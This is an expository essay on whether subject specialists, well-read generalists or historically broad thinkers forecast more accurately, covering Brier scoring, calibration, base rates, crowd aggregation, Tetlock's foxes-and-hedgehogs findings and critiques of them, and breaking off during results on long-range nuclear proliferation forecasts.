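# Specialists, Generalists and Historical Knowledge in Forecasting

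## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is to happen. Governments, companies and charities buy many forecasts and have to decide whom to ask. They might ask a specialist, whose training or work centres on the field in question, such as an epidemiologist for an epidemic or a scholar of Iran for Iranian politics. Or they might ask a generalist, who is well informed but has no special training in that field. Since the 1980s, psychologists and political scientists have tried to find out which of the two forecasts more accurately. A related question is whether people who know the history of many periods and countries see trouble coming sooner than people who do not.

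If well-read outsiders forecast as well as specialists, a ministry can put its questions to a standing panel of outsiders and save the specialists for other work. If they do worse, the ministry will get precise numbers from a panel that barely understands the subject. Some organisations ask several groups, but someone must still decide whom to believe when the groups disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), researchers put the same questions about artificial intelligence to experts in the field, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public.

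Confidence is a poor basis for that decision. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), the psychologist describes a television producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years, while the other sees forces on both sides and expects little change. The producer books the first. Forecasters also can't be relied on to judge their own accuracy. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), recounts how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq defended their prediction of weapons of mass destruction after none were found. Some said the weapons would still turn up, some that Iraq had moved them to Syria, and others that overestimating the threat had been the right mistake to make. Such disputes are a reason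 to score forecasts by rules that everyone accepts in advance.

### Three comparisons under one name

People who ask whether specialists or generalists forecast better may mean any of three comparisons, and evidence on one is often little help in judging the others.

The simplest comparison is between specialists and educated outsiders answering the same questions, though researchers have to choose where to draw the line between the two groups. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. In 1997, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale and were asked to choose the top two points only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. Everyone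 else in the sample was a non-expert. A scholar of civil wars could therefore be a specialist on secession and a generalist on nuclear weapons in the same questionnaire. The researchers call this measure crude and would have preferred something like the board examinations that doctors sit. Tetlock calls an expert who forecasts outside their field a "dilettante", and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog summary of his 2005 book, uses the word in the same sense. These dilettantes are highly educated professionals, so a tie between them and specialists would not show how well a random member of the public would do.

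Another comparison is between styles of thinking among experts. Tetlock took the terms "fox" and "hedgehog" from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous: the fox knows many things, the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events by a single idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse. Foxes draw on many ideas, tolerate contradictions between them and readily revise their views. The labels describe how people reason, not how much they know.

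Suppose a client asks an economist who has studied Japan's central bank for twenty years whether it will raise interest rates by June. She checks how often the bank has moved after similar inflation figures, reads what bond traders expect, talks to a colleague who thinks she is wrong, and raises her estimate from 40% to 55% when new wage data come out. She is both a specialist and a fox. Another economist with the same training attributes every decision the bank makes to Japan's ageing population. He is a specialist and a hedgehog. A newspaper reader with no training in economics could reason in either way. So a finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs does not by itself show that generalists forecast better than specialists.

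The remaining comparison is between specialists and people with a record of accuracy. Tetlock and his collaborators used the name "superforecasters" for the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most discussions treat superforecasters as generalists, and on most questions they are, but they are also practiced, motivated and selected for accuracy. If they beat specialists who were not selected that way, the selection might be the cause. A fairer comparison would be with the most accurate specialists.

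technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review from a small research consultancy, insist on separating the claim that good forecasters beat the public, the claim that they beat simple statistical models, and the much bolder claim that they beat experts. One of the reviewers also thinks that Tetlock's 2005 book cannot settle the last of these, since nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock gathered his data.

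### The Brier score

A pundit who says that a coup is "a real possibility" can claim success whatever happens. Researchers therefore ask for a probability, and most grade it with the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower scores are better.

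A forecaster who puts 90% on an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.81. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. The scale runs from 0 to 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used a slightly different version. He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2 and a constant 50% scored 0.5. Both versions are still in use, and scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same one.

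The errors are squared so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% would worsen it to 0.25, and saying 100% to 0.30. Without the squaring, the score would no longer be proper. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that a score based on the plain distance between forecast and outcome would favour people who always say 0% or 100%.

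The Brier score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.9998, although the first thought it a hundred times as likely. Some researchers therefore add a logarithmic score, in which the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to an event that then happens approaches zero.

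### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have similar Brier scores even if one has better calibration and the other has better discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

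Three forecasters predict the chance of rain in a town for each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Anna says 30% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, because they are always the same. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days he says 10%, and it rains on 6. Carla picks out the same 40 days as Ben but says 100% on those and 0% on the rest.

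| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The Brier score equals the calibration error, plus the difficulty of the questions, minus discrimination (which statisticians call "resolution"). Difficulty here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. Carla can tell wet days from dry ones as well as Ben can, but she scores worse than Anna because she is far too confident. A specialist may likewise know a field well enough to sort likely events from unlikely ones, and then lose the whole advantage through overconfidence. Studies that report only the total Brier score can't show whether this has happened.

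The difficulty term also means that only forecasters who answered the same questions should be ranked together. A person who merely states the overall frequency scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but less than 0.05 on events that happen one time in twenty. An expert on coups who scores 0.05 has therefore not outdone an expert on elections who scores 0.15.

The questions also need to be moderately difficult, because specialists and generalists will score about the same on questions that are too hard or too easy, even if they differ in what they know. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, and that it takes no expertise to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb.

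### Base rates and reference classes

Anna's 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Those past cases are called the reference class. Many forecasters start from a base rate and then adjust for what is special about the current case.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook in Israel. He asked each member to estimate privately when they would finish, and the guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. Fox had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's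 figure a fluke, and one story proves nothing about specialists in general, but it shows that someone can know about past cases without using them in a forecast.

One difficulty with base rates is that someone must choose the reference class. For example, India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2006. They made up 1.5% of the world's roughly 200 countries, but 14% of the 21 candidates that Tetlock's team listed in 1988 after judging which countries had a weapons programme or could plausibly start one. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster's final estimate will be quite different depending on which one they start from.

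Any reference class can become misleading if the underlying causes change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland considers the chance that AI will help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. At the time, mathematicians had solved one since the list appeared in 2000, which suggests one solution every 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems were about a century old on average, so the true pace was slower. But both rates describe mathematicians working without capable AI, and he also weighed the pace of AI progress. Choosing a good reference class and noticing when it no longer applies takes some knowledge of the subject, and much of the disagreement between specialists and generalists is about how much.

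### Crowds and individuals

Aggregation means combining many people's forecasts into one. It reliably improves accuracy, and the improvement can be large enough to hide any difference between kinds of forecaster. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a classroom exercise in which Jack Soll asks students to guess the dollar value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. The right answer is $69. A student picked at random missed by $45 on average, the average of two students' guesses missed by $35, and the class as a whole came within a dollar.

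Part of the reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it "bracketing" when two estimates fall on either side of the truth, and show that averaging must then beat the average judge. Probabilities for a yes-or-no event cannot bracket the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, but the squaring in the Brier score produces a gain anyway. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The gain over their mean score is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when people disagree more. The 90% forecast still did better than the average, but before the event nobody knew for certain which of the two forecasts would be better.

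Suppose that ten generalists have individual scores averaging 0.20, and that combining their forecasts into an average gives the panel a score of 0.16. A lone specialist scores 0.18. The panel beats her even though she is better than its typical member, and a panel of ten specialists like her might well have beaten it. For this reason, technicalities and colleagues ask for a comparison between a crowd of forecasters and a crowd of experts.

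The two groups' forecasts must also be combined in the same way. Suppose the base rate for some event is 10% and three people each hold a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies a rise to 30%. Their simple average is 30%, but a person who held all three pieces would go to about 86%. Some formulas correct for this by pushing the average further from the base rate, and others give more weight to people with good records. If a study uses such a formula for one group and a plain average for the other, the result may reflect the formula more than the forecasters.

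### Three positions

Those who favour generalists hold that a well-informed outsider who reasons carefully will forecast about as well as a specialist, and sometimes better. They think extra knowledge of a subject soon adds little to accuracy. Specialists also have a professional stake in their subject, which may lead them to overrate its dangers or the power of their own theories.

Defenders of specialists answer that this depends on the field. Deep knowledge ought to improve scores where the same causes lead to similar outcomes from case to case and practitioners soon learn whether they were right. In such fields, an outsider with a base rate will miss what the specialist can see in the particular case.

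The argument for historical breadth is that a person who knows many periods and places has more cases to compare with the present, and will recognise a developing problem while others still think it unprecedented. Part of this claim can be tested in the same way as the other two, since knowing more cases should lead to better reference classes and so to better Brier scores. The other part is harder to test, because the historian's advantage, if there is one, may lie in thinking of new questions, and a Brier score only measures accuracy on questions that somebody has already asked.

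## The case for generalists: Tetlock's study of political experts

Most arguments for generalists go back to a single study. From 1984 to 2004, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), when he knew how thousands of his questions had turned out. Specialists had predicted events in their own fields about as well as experts from other fields had predicted those same events.

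### People, questions and baselines

Tetlock recruited 284 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that they typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) explain in their *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he asked them about regions and subjects both inside and outside their expertise, so each person answered some questions as a specialist and others as a dilettante. For example, a scholar of the Soviet Union might have to forecast Canadian politics.

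Comparing specialists with dilettantes is a good way to isolate the value of knowing a field. The two groups had similar schooling and jobs, so if the specialists had done much better, their knowledge of the subject would have been the obvious reason.

Most questions had three possible outcomes. Participants rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Collins gives the examples of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead.

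Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, mention some 28,000 predictions in the study, while Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts. The figures probably differ because a question with three outcomes produces three probabilities. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500, and a small share of questions with only two outcomes would bring the total to 28,000. Even the smaller figure amounts to about a hundred questions per person.

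Tetlock compared these forecasts with several baselines. The simplest was the "chimp", a random guesser that gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. Some statistical rules predicted that events would happen as often as they had in the recent past, and others assumed the latest trend in each case would continue. The most elaborate baselines were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity such as inflation from its earlier values and those of related quantities. The blog summary *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero.

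| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation from each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Base rate for the forecast period itself | 0 |
| Random guessing ("chimp") | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, narrow reference class | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, broad reference class | −0.045 |

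The rule that tied with the average expert had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could have known until the period was over. The two rules that used only recent base rates did worse than even random guessing. So an outsider who relied only on a recent base rate would have done worse than the experts on these questions.

The best models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Past data therefore contained much information that the experts failed to use. Collins partly excuses them because they were filling in a long questionnaire with nothing at stake and probably answered many questions without much thought. He adds that this makes it harder to understand why they did so poorly in their own fields, where they might already have had a model to use.

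### Specialists, dilettantes and students

The specialists did barely better than the dilettantes, if at all. Both groups gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, but the specialists did so more, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same title.

The only laypeople in the study were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did much worse than the experts and even worse than the chimp. Collins says that commentators rarely mention this result, and that anyone dismayed by the experts should be more afraid of forecasts by the general public.

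Overconfidence badly hurt the experts' scores. According to Caux Round Table's *Elite Expertise?* (2019), events that they called impossible happened 15% of the time, and events that they called certain failed to happen more than 25% of the time. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. The experts did know something about which events were likely, but on yes-or-no questions, a forecaster that overconfident gets a Brier score no better than one who answers 50% to everything.

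Poor calibration also explains how educated students can score worse than a chimp. The chimp gives the same probabilities every time, so it has no discrimination, and anyone who scores worse must be more poorly calibrated.

Tetlock also looked for traits that correlated with accuracy. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and whether the experts worked at a university made no significant difference. However, nearly all the experts were highly educated and experienced, so comparing them could reveal little about the effect of lacking education or experience. The undergraduates, who had less of both, forecast very poorly.

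More famous experts made slightly worse forecasts. In *Everybody’s an Expert*, his review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Menand quotes Tetlock's remark that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". Fame may have made them overconfident, but producers and editors could equally have chosen them because they were confident.

Some people did forecast consistently well. LeCompte reports that those who did best on short-term questions also tended to do best on long-term ones and on questions outside their own fields. This supports the case for generalists because it suggests that part of forecasting skill carries over between subjects. But Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the average expert found it easiest to beat chance one year ahead and came close to chance at three to five years.

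From these results, Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge soon stops improving forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock put this point at about the level of someone who reads a publication like *The Economist* attentively. Beyond that, they write, the value added by doctorates and professorships is "disconcertingly close to zero". They compare this to weather forecasting, where better science improves forecasts for the next few days, but nobody can forecast past a certain point.

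Armstrong had reached this conclusion before Tetlock. Tschoegl and Armstrong recall that Armstrong reviewed about a dozen small studies in 1980 and found that expertise above a low threshold did not improve accuracy. There was also some evidence that the most expert people used new information less effectively. Armstrong called his conclusion the "seersucker theory": however much evidence there is that seers do not exist, suckers will pay for them.

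### Foxes and hedgehogs

Thinking style was the best predictor of accuracy. Tetlock placed participants on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" as they piled up reasons for a conclusion, while foxes were more likely to say "however". Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call an event certain or impossible.

Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, with the chimp, Tetlock's stand-in for random guessing, between them. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. The foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, over short and long periods, and inside and outside their own fields. This consistency is some evidence against a fluke, which is a concern because Tetlock picked out thinking style after comparing many traits.

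How forecasters thought mattered much more to their accuracy than what they believed. Forecasters on the left did about as well as those on the right, and moderates did somewhat better than extremists. Among foxes, extreme views made little difference, but extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones.

The most important result for the dispute between generalists and specialists is that specialised knowledge helped foxes and harmed hedgehogs. Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, as one would expect if knowledge is useful, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. LeCompte notes that hedgehogs were especially weak on long-term questions in their own field. Specialists and dilettantes tied overall because these gains and losses roughly cancelled in the average.

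Deep knowledge of a subject helped foxes forecast it, which weakens the usual argument for generalists. A minister choosing one person from Tetlock's sample should have picked a fox who specialised in the subject, and should have preferred an outsider only if the alternative was a specialist hedgehog. Summaries of the book give the direction of these effects more often than their size, so it is hard to say how much better the specialist fox would have been than a fox from another field.

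The choice between a fox and a hedgehog would have mattered less to a minister who could average the forecasts of a panel. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs made bigger mistakes, but they held very different big ideas, so many of their mistakes were in opposite directions and cancelled out. Tetlock also considered several defences of hedgehogs and tried scoring rules that gave extra credit for bold successes or near misses, but no reasonable adjustment closed the gap between individual foxes and hedgehogs.

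### Why knowledge might make a forecaster worse

The proposed explanation for why some people forecast worse when they know more is that they use their knowledge to defend a favourite theory. When a country fails to break up, a specialist who believes that nationalism drives everything can cite a forgotten treaty or a split in the separatist party to explain why the break-up has only been delayed, while an outsider with the same belief has little to say. In LeCompte's version, the more hedgehogs know, the less flexible their thinking becomes. Rigid views also do more damage to forecasts that look further ahead, which would explain why hedgehogs' long-term forecasts were so poor.

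Tetlock tested how readily people revised their beliefs by asking them, before the outcome was known, how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives how much they should change their minds. When events went against them, foxes made 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%. When events went their way, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

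To see what these percentages mean, imagine a scholar in 1988 who is 80% sure that hardliners hold the real power in Moscow. She thinks there is a 90% chance that they will remove Gorbachev by the end of 1990 if she is right about them, and a 30% chance if she is wrong. He is still in office when the time is up. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in her theory should fall from 80% to 36%:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

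A typical fox would drop to about 54%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 72%. If the hardliners had removed Gorbachev, her confidence should have risen to 92%. A typical fox would have risen to about 87% and a typical hedgehog to about 90%. Hedgehogs thus raised their confidence by most of the amount they should have when they were right, but lowered it by only about a fifth of the amount they should have when they were wrong. This let them stay sure of a theory that often failed, and some became more confident after a failure.

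Many experts said that an event they had predicted had nearly happened, so the miss should not count against them. Collins notes that almost none of them made the same excuse for rivals whose predictions had failed.

The figures on revision show that hedgehogs are stubborn, but not that knowledge made them so, because they compare hedgehogs with foxes rather than specialists with dilettantes. Testing that would require comparing how much the same hedgehogs revised their beliefs inside and outside their own fields.

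Another of Tetlock's experiments comes closer to testing how knowledge affects forecasts. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then split the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should add up to 1, and they did for the simple question, but for the scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average. Each scenario seemed plausible once people had pictured it, so they gave it too much probability. LeCompte reports that imagining scenarios affected specialists more than dilettantes, and that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo. This fits the finding that specialists overpredicted change, since someone who knows a country well can think of many ways for it to fall apart.

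Foxes suffered most from this exercise. Their probabilities added up to 2.09, and when Tetlock had them adjust the numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Hedgehogs, who dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, were hardly affected. So knowledge can mislead open-minded people too, by supplying more possibilities than they can weigh sensibly.

### Epstein's case for breadth

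The journalist David Epstein used Tetlock's study to argue for breadth in the Atlantic article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) and in his book *Range: Why Generalists Triumph in a Specialized World*. According to the publicity for his interview in William Blair's *Tiger vs. Roger* (2019), the book argues that generalists are better placed than specialists to do well in most fields.

In the article, Epstein contrasts the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon, who each argued from a single discipline about whether population growth would exhaust the world's resources, with scholars who drew on opposing views. New Savanna's *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019) quotes a passage about some of these scholars from Tetlock's study. They accepted both that Gorbachev was a real reformer and that the Soviet Union had lost its legitimacy outside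 Russia, although these points belonged to opposing camps. A few combined the two points and saw that reform might soon bring the Soviet Union down. Epstein calls such people "integrators" and writes that they beat their colleagues in almost every way, above all on long-term predictions.

The example shows how combining arguments can help. A scholar who accepted only that Gorbachev was sincere would have expected a reformed Soviet Union, and one who accepted only that the union lacked legitimacy might have expected it to survive by force, as it had before. But Epstein's integrators were scholars, and nothing in the example suggests that they knew less about the Soviet Union than the colleagues they beat. Their success is an argument for breadth among specialists, but it does not show that someone who had read a little about many countries would have foreseen the collapse. Their lead on long-term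 questions also does not mean that they could see far ahead, because they were compared with hedgehogs, who did worst on those questions.

Other readers have gone further than Epstein. Levine, in *on hedgehogs and foxes*, describes foxes as "flexible and curious generalists" and hedgehogs as specialists with deep expertise, which turns a finding about thinking style into one about knowledge. The Caux Round Table took Epstein's article as reassuring evidence that general wisdom drawn from ethics and principles can be more reliable than professional expertise. Tetlock found nearly the opposite, because a person who judges every case by a few general principles is more like a hedgehog than a fox.

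### Who the dilettantes were

Princeton University Press's description of the 2017 edition of Tetlock's book calls the people he compared with experts "well-informed laity", but these dilettantes were professionals, and many would have known a good deal about neighbouring fields. For example, an economist who studies Brazil has useful ideas about inflation in Argentina, and a specialist in European elections knows how often incumbent governments lose.

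The study therefore covers only two points on a long scale of political knowledge. Berkeley undergraduates did terribly, while professionals did about equally well inside and outside their fields. Accuracy must rise somewhere between the two groups, but nobody can tell from these data whether an attentive newspaper reader would score closer to the students or to the professionals. Gardner and Tetlock estimate that the returns to knowledge run out at about that reader's level. They may be right, but Tetlock had not tested such readers as a separate group. It is also unclear whether the students did badly for lack of political knowledge, because they were younger than the professionals and less used to making this kind of judgement.

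Tetlock's results suggest that an organisation could ask a good analyst of one region to cover another without losing much accuracy on the kinds of questions he asked. They give it little reason to replace its analysts with well-read members of the public.

### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Tetlock's choice of questions. In *Tackling Tetlock*, a December 2005 post now on the blog Bet On It, he points to a rule in the book's appendix that questions should not strike the experts as dumb. Caplan thinks this rule excluded questions on which a field had a solid consensus and left the ones that experts still argued about. On his reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that their core knowledge is unreliable. Marginal Revolution's *Don’t trust expert predictions* (2005) contains a similar caveat, that we should assume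 experts are usually wrong in their *novel* predictions.

Two years later, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan put the complaint more sharply, saying that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. They were too easy for chimps because Tetlock offered three outcomes to choose from. Asked for next year's growth rate with no options, a random guesser might say 40% or minus 300%, while any economist would name a plausible figure. By offering three ranges divided at 1.75% and 3.25%, Tetlock gave the guesser much of what the economist knew. Caplan also complained that Tetlock did too little to stop demagogues from using the book to argue that ordinary people know as much as experts, even though the one group of laypeople in it had done very badly.

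Caplan is right that a narrow win over the chimp is a poor measure of how much experts know, because a field's most reliable knowledge often concerns questions its members no longer think worth asking. But his objection is a weaker explanation for the tie with the dilettantes, who had the same three options and faced the same hard questions. Easy questions would have raised the dilettantes' scores too, unless the specialists agreed on something that experts in other fields did not know. Economics probably has many such questions, and Caplan himself has studied how far economists' beliefs differ from the public's. If Tetlock left them out, he may have understated what specialists can do. Robin Hanson, another economist, commented on the original Econlib post that this was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

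The objection also doesn't apply to the experts' poor performance against statistical forecasts. Collins agrees that Tetlock's format made random guessing look better, but thinks experts should be judged against simple extrapolation, which they failed to match.

Tetlock's later writing partly supports Caplan's position. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner stress that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, not all of them. He has also defended leaving out easy questions, arguing that they make it too easy to demonstrate skill. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank forecasters, but a test without easy questions can't measure everything a specialist knows.

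Tetlock has also complained about how people use the book. He and his colleagues write that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union in 2016, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed him. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* calls it a devastating critique of experts. Tetlock himself thinks the experts struggled to beat colleagues from other fields, and to beat base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but that he never showed their forecasts to be worthless.

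Tetlock is partly to blame, as he half admits. He had used the image of the dart-throwing chimp, and he writes that he didn't mind the joke at first because it drew attention to his research. As late as 2011, he and Gardner still described the average expert as only a bit better than the chimp. That was a fair summary of the average score, but it left out the foxes who gained from knowing their subject. It also averaged over very different kinds of question. When Tetlock and his colleagues later scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists on one topic but not on another.

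## The case for specialists: fields where causes are regular

Specialists clearly outdo outsiders in some kinds of work. An experienced fire captain, for example, can often tell that a burning house is about to collapse. Tetlock's experts, however, did poorly on political questions. The usual explanation for the difference is that experience improves people's judgement only if their field is regular enough to learn from.

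### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman documented how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The field must offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

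Nurses who care for newborns in intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader doesn't meet the first condition, because any public information that could predict a share's price would already have moved it.

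Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they are good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. A scholar may likewise explain a country's current politics very well but have no skill at predicting what its politics will be in ten years. She may never notice that she lacks this skill, because feedback on long-term forecasts is slow, rare and ambiguous.

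Feedback can also be misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before giving his diagnosis, and he was always right, because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth calls a learning environment "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" if it is accurate and plentiful.

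In a kind environment, people also learn in a situation that closely matches the one where they apply what they have learned. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who selects staff with a test. He never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, so he can't learn whether the test turns away good people. If the recruits also get excellent mentors, he may credit the test with their success. Specialists in world politics can have a similar problem. Someone who learned how the Soviet Union worked in the 1970s had plenty of experience by 1990, but much of it was with a system that was about to disappear.

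Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was about as unfavourable to skill as a field could be. They called the field a "zero-validity environment" and the task "simply impossible", and asked readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their main evidence was Tetlock's 2005 study. They describe it as showing that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, but Tetlock had not tested such readers. Most of his questions were also about events only a few years ahead. He had, however, asked a few people about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers.

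### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Tetlock and colleagues had long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In 1988, they counted people as specialists on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, if they agreed that "a good portion" of their careers had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Four of the 13 did. In 1997, specialists had to have written on the subject, a stricter test that 11 of the 34 passed. Nine passed the same test for secession, civil war and border disputes, and the same person could be a specialist on both topics. The generalists in each comparison were the rest of the sample, highly educated people much like the dilettantes in Tetlock's main study.

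Participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The list differed slightly between the two years. India and Pakistan met both conditions in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so five of the 42 country forecasts (12%) were for countries that met the conditions within 25 years.

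In 1997, participants also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to secession or have its border with a neighbour redrawn. Nine of these changes happened within 25 years, including the secession in Sudan and border changes between Russia and Ukraine.

Participants spent only about a minute on each country. Hardly anyone involved expected to find skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, so the questions were a side project for the researchers too.

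| Topic and period | Share that changed | Brier score of base rate | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

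The base rate in this table has the same unfair advantage of hindsight as the one in Tetlock's main study, but both groups still beat it on both topics at 10 and 25 years.

### Nuclear proliferation

Across all three periods, the specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 on proliferation and the generalists 0.057. Nearly all of the difference came from discrimination, on which the specialists scored 0.046 and the generalists 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003. So, unlike many of the experts in Tetlock's main study, the specialists did not lose the benefit of their knowledge through overconfidence.

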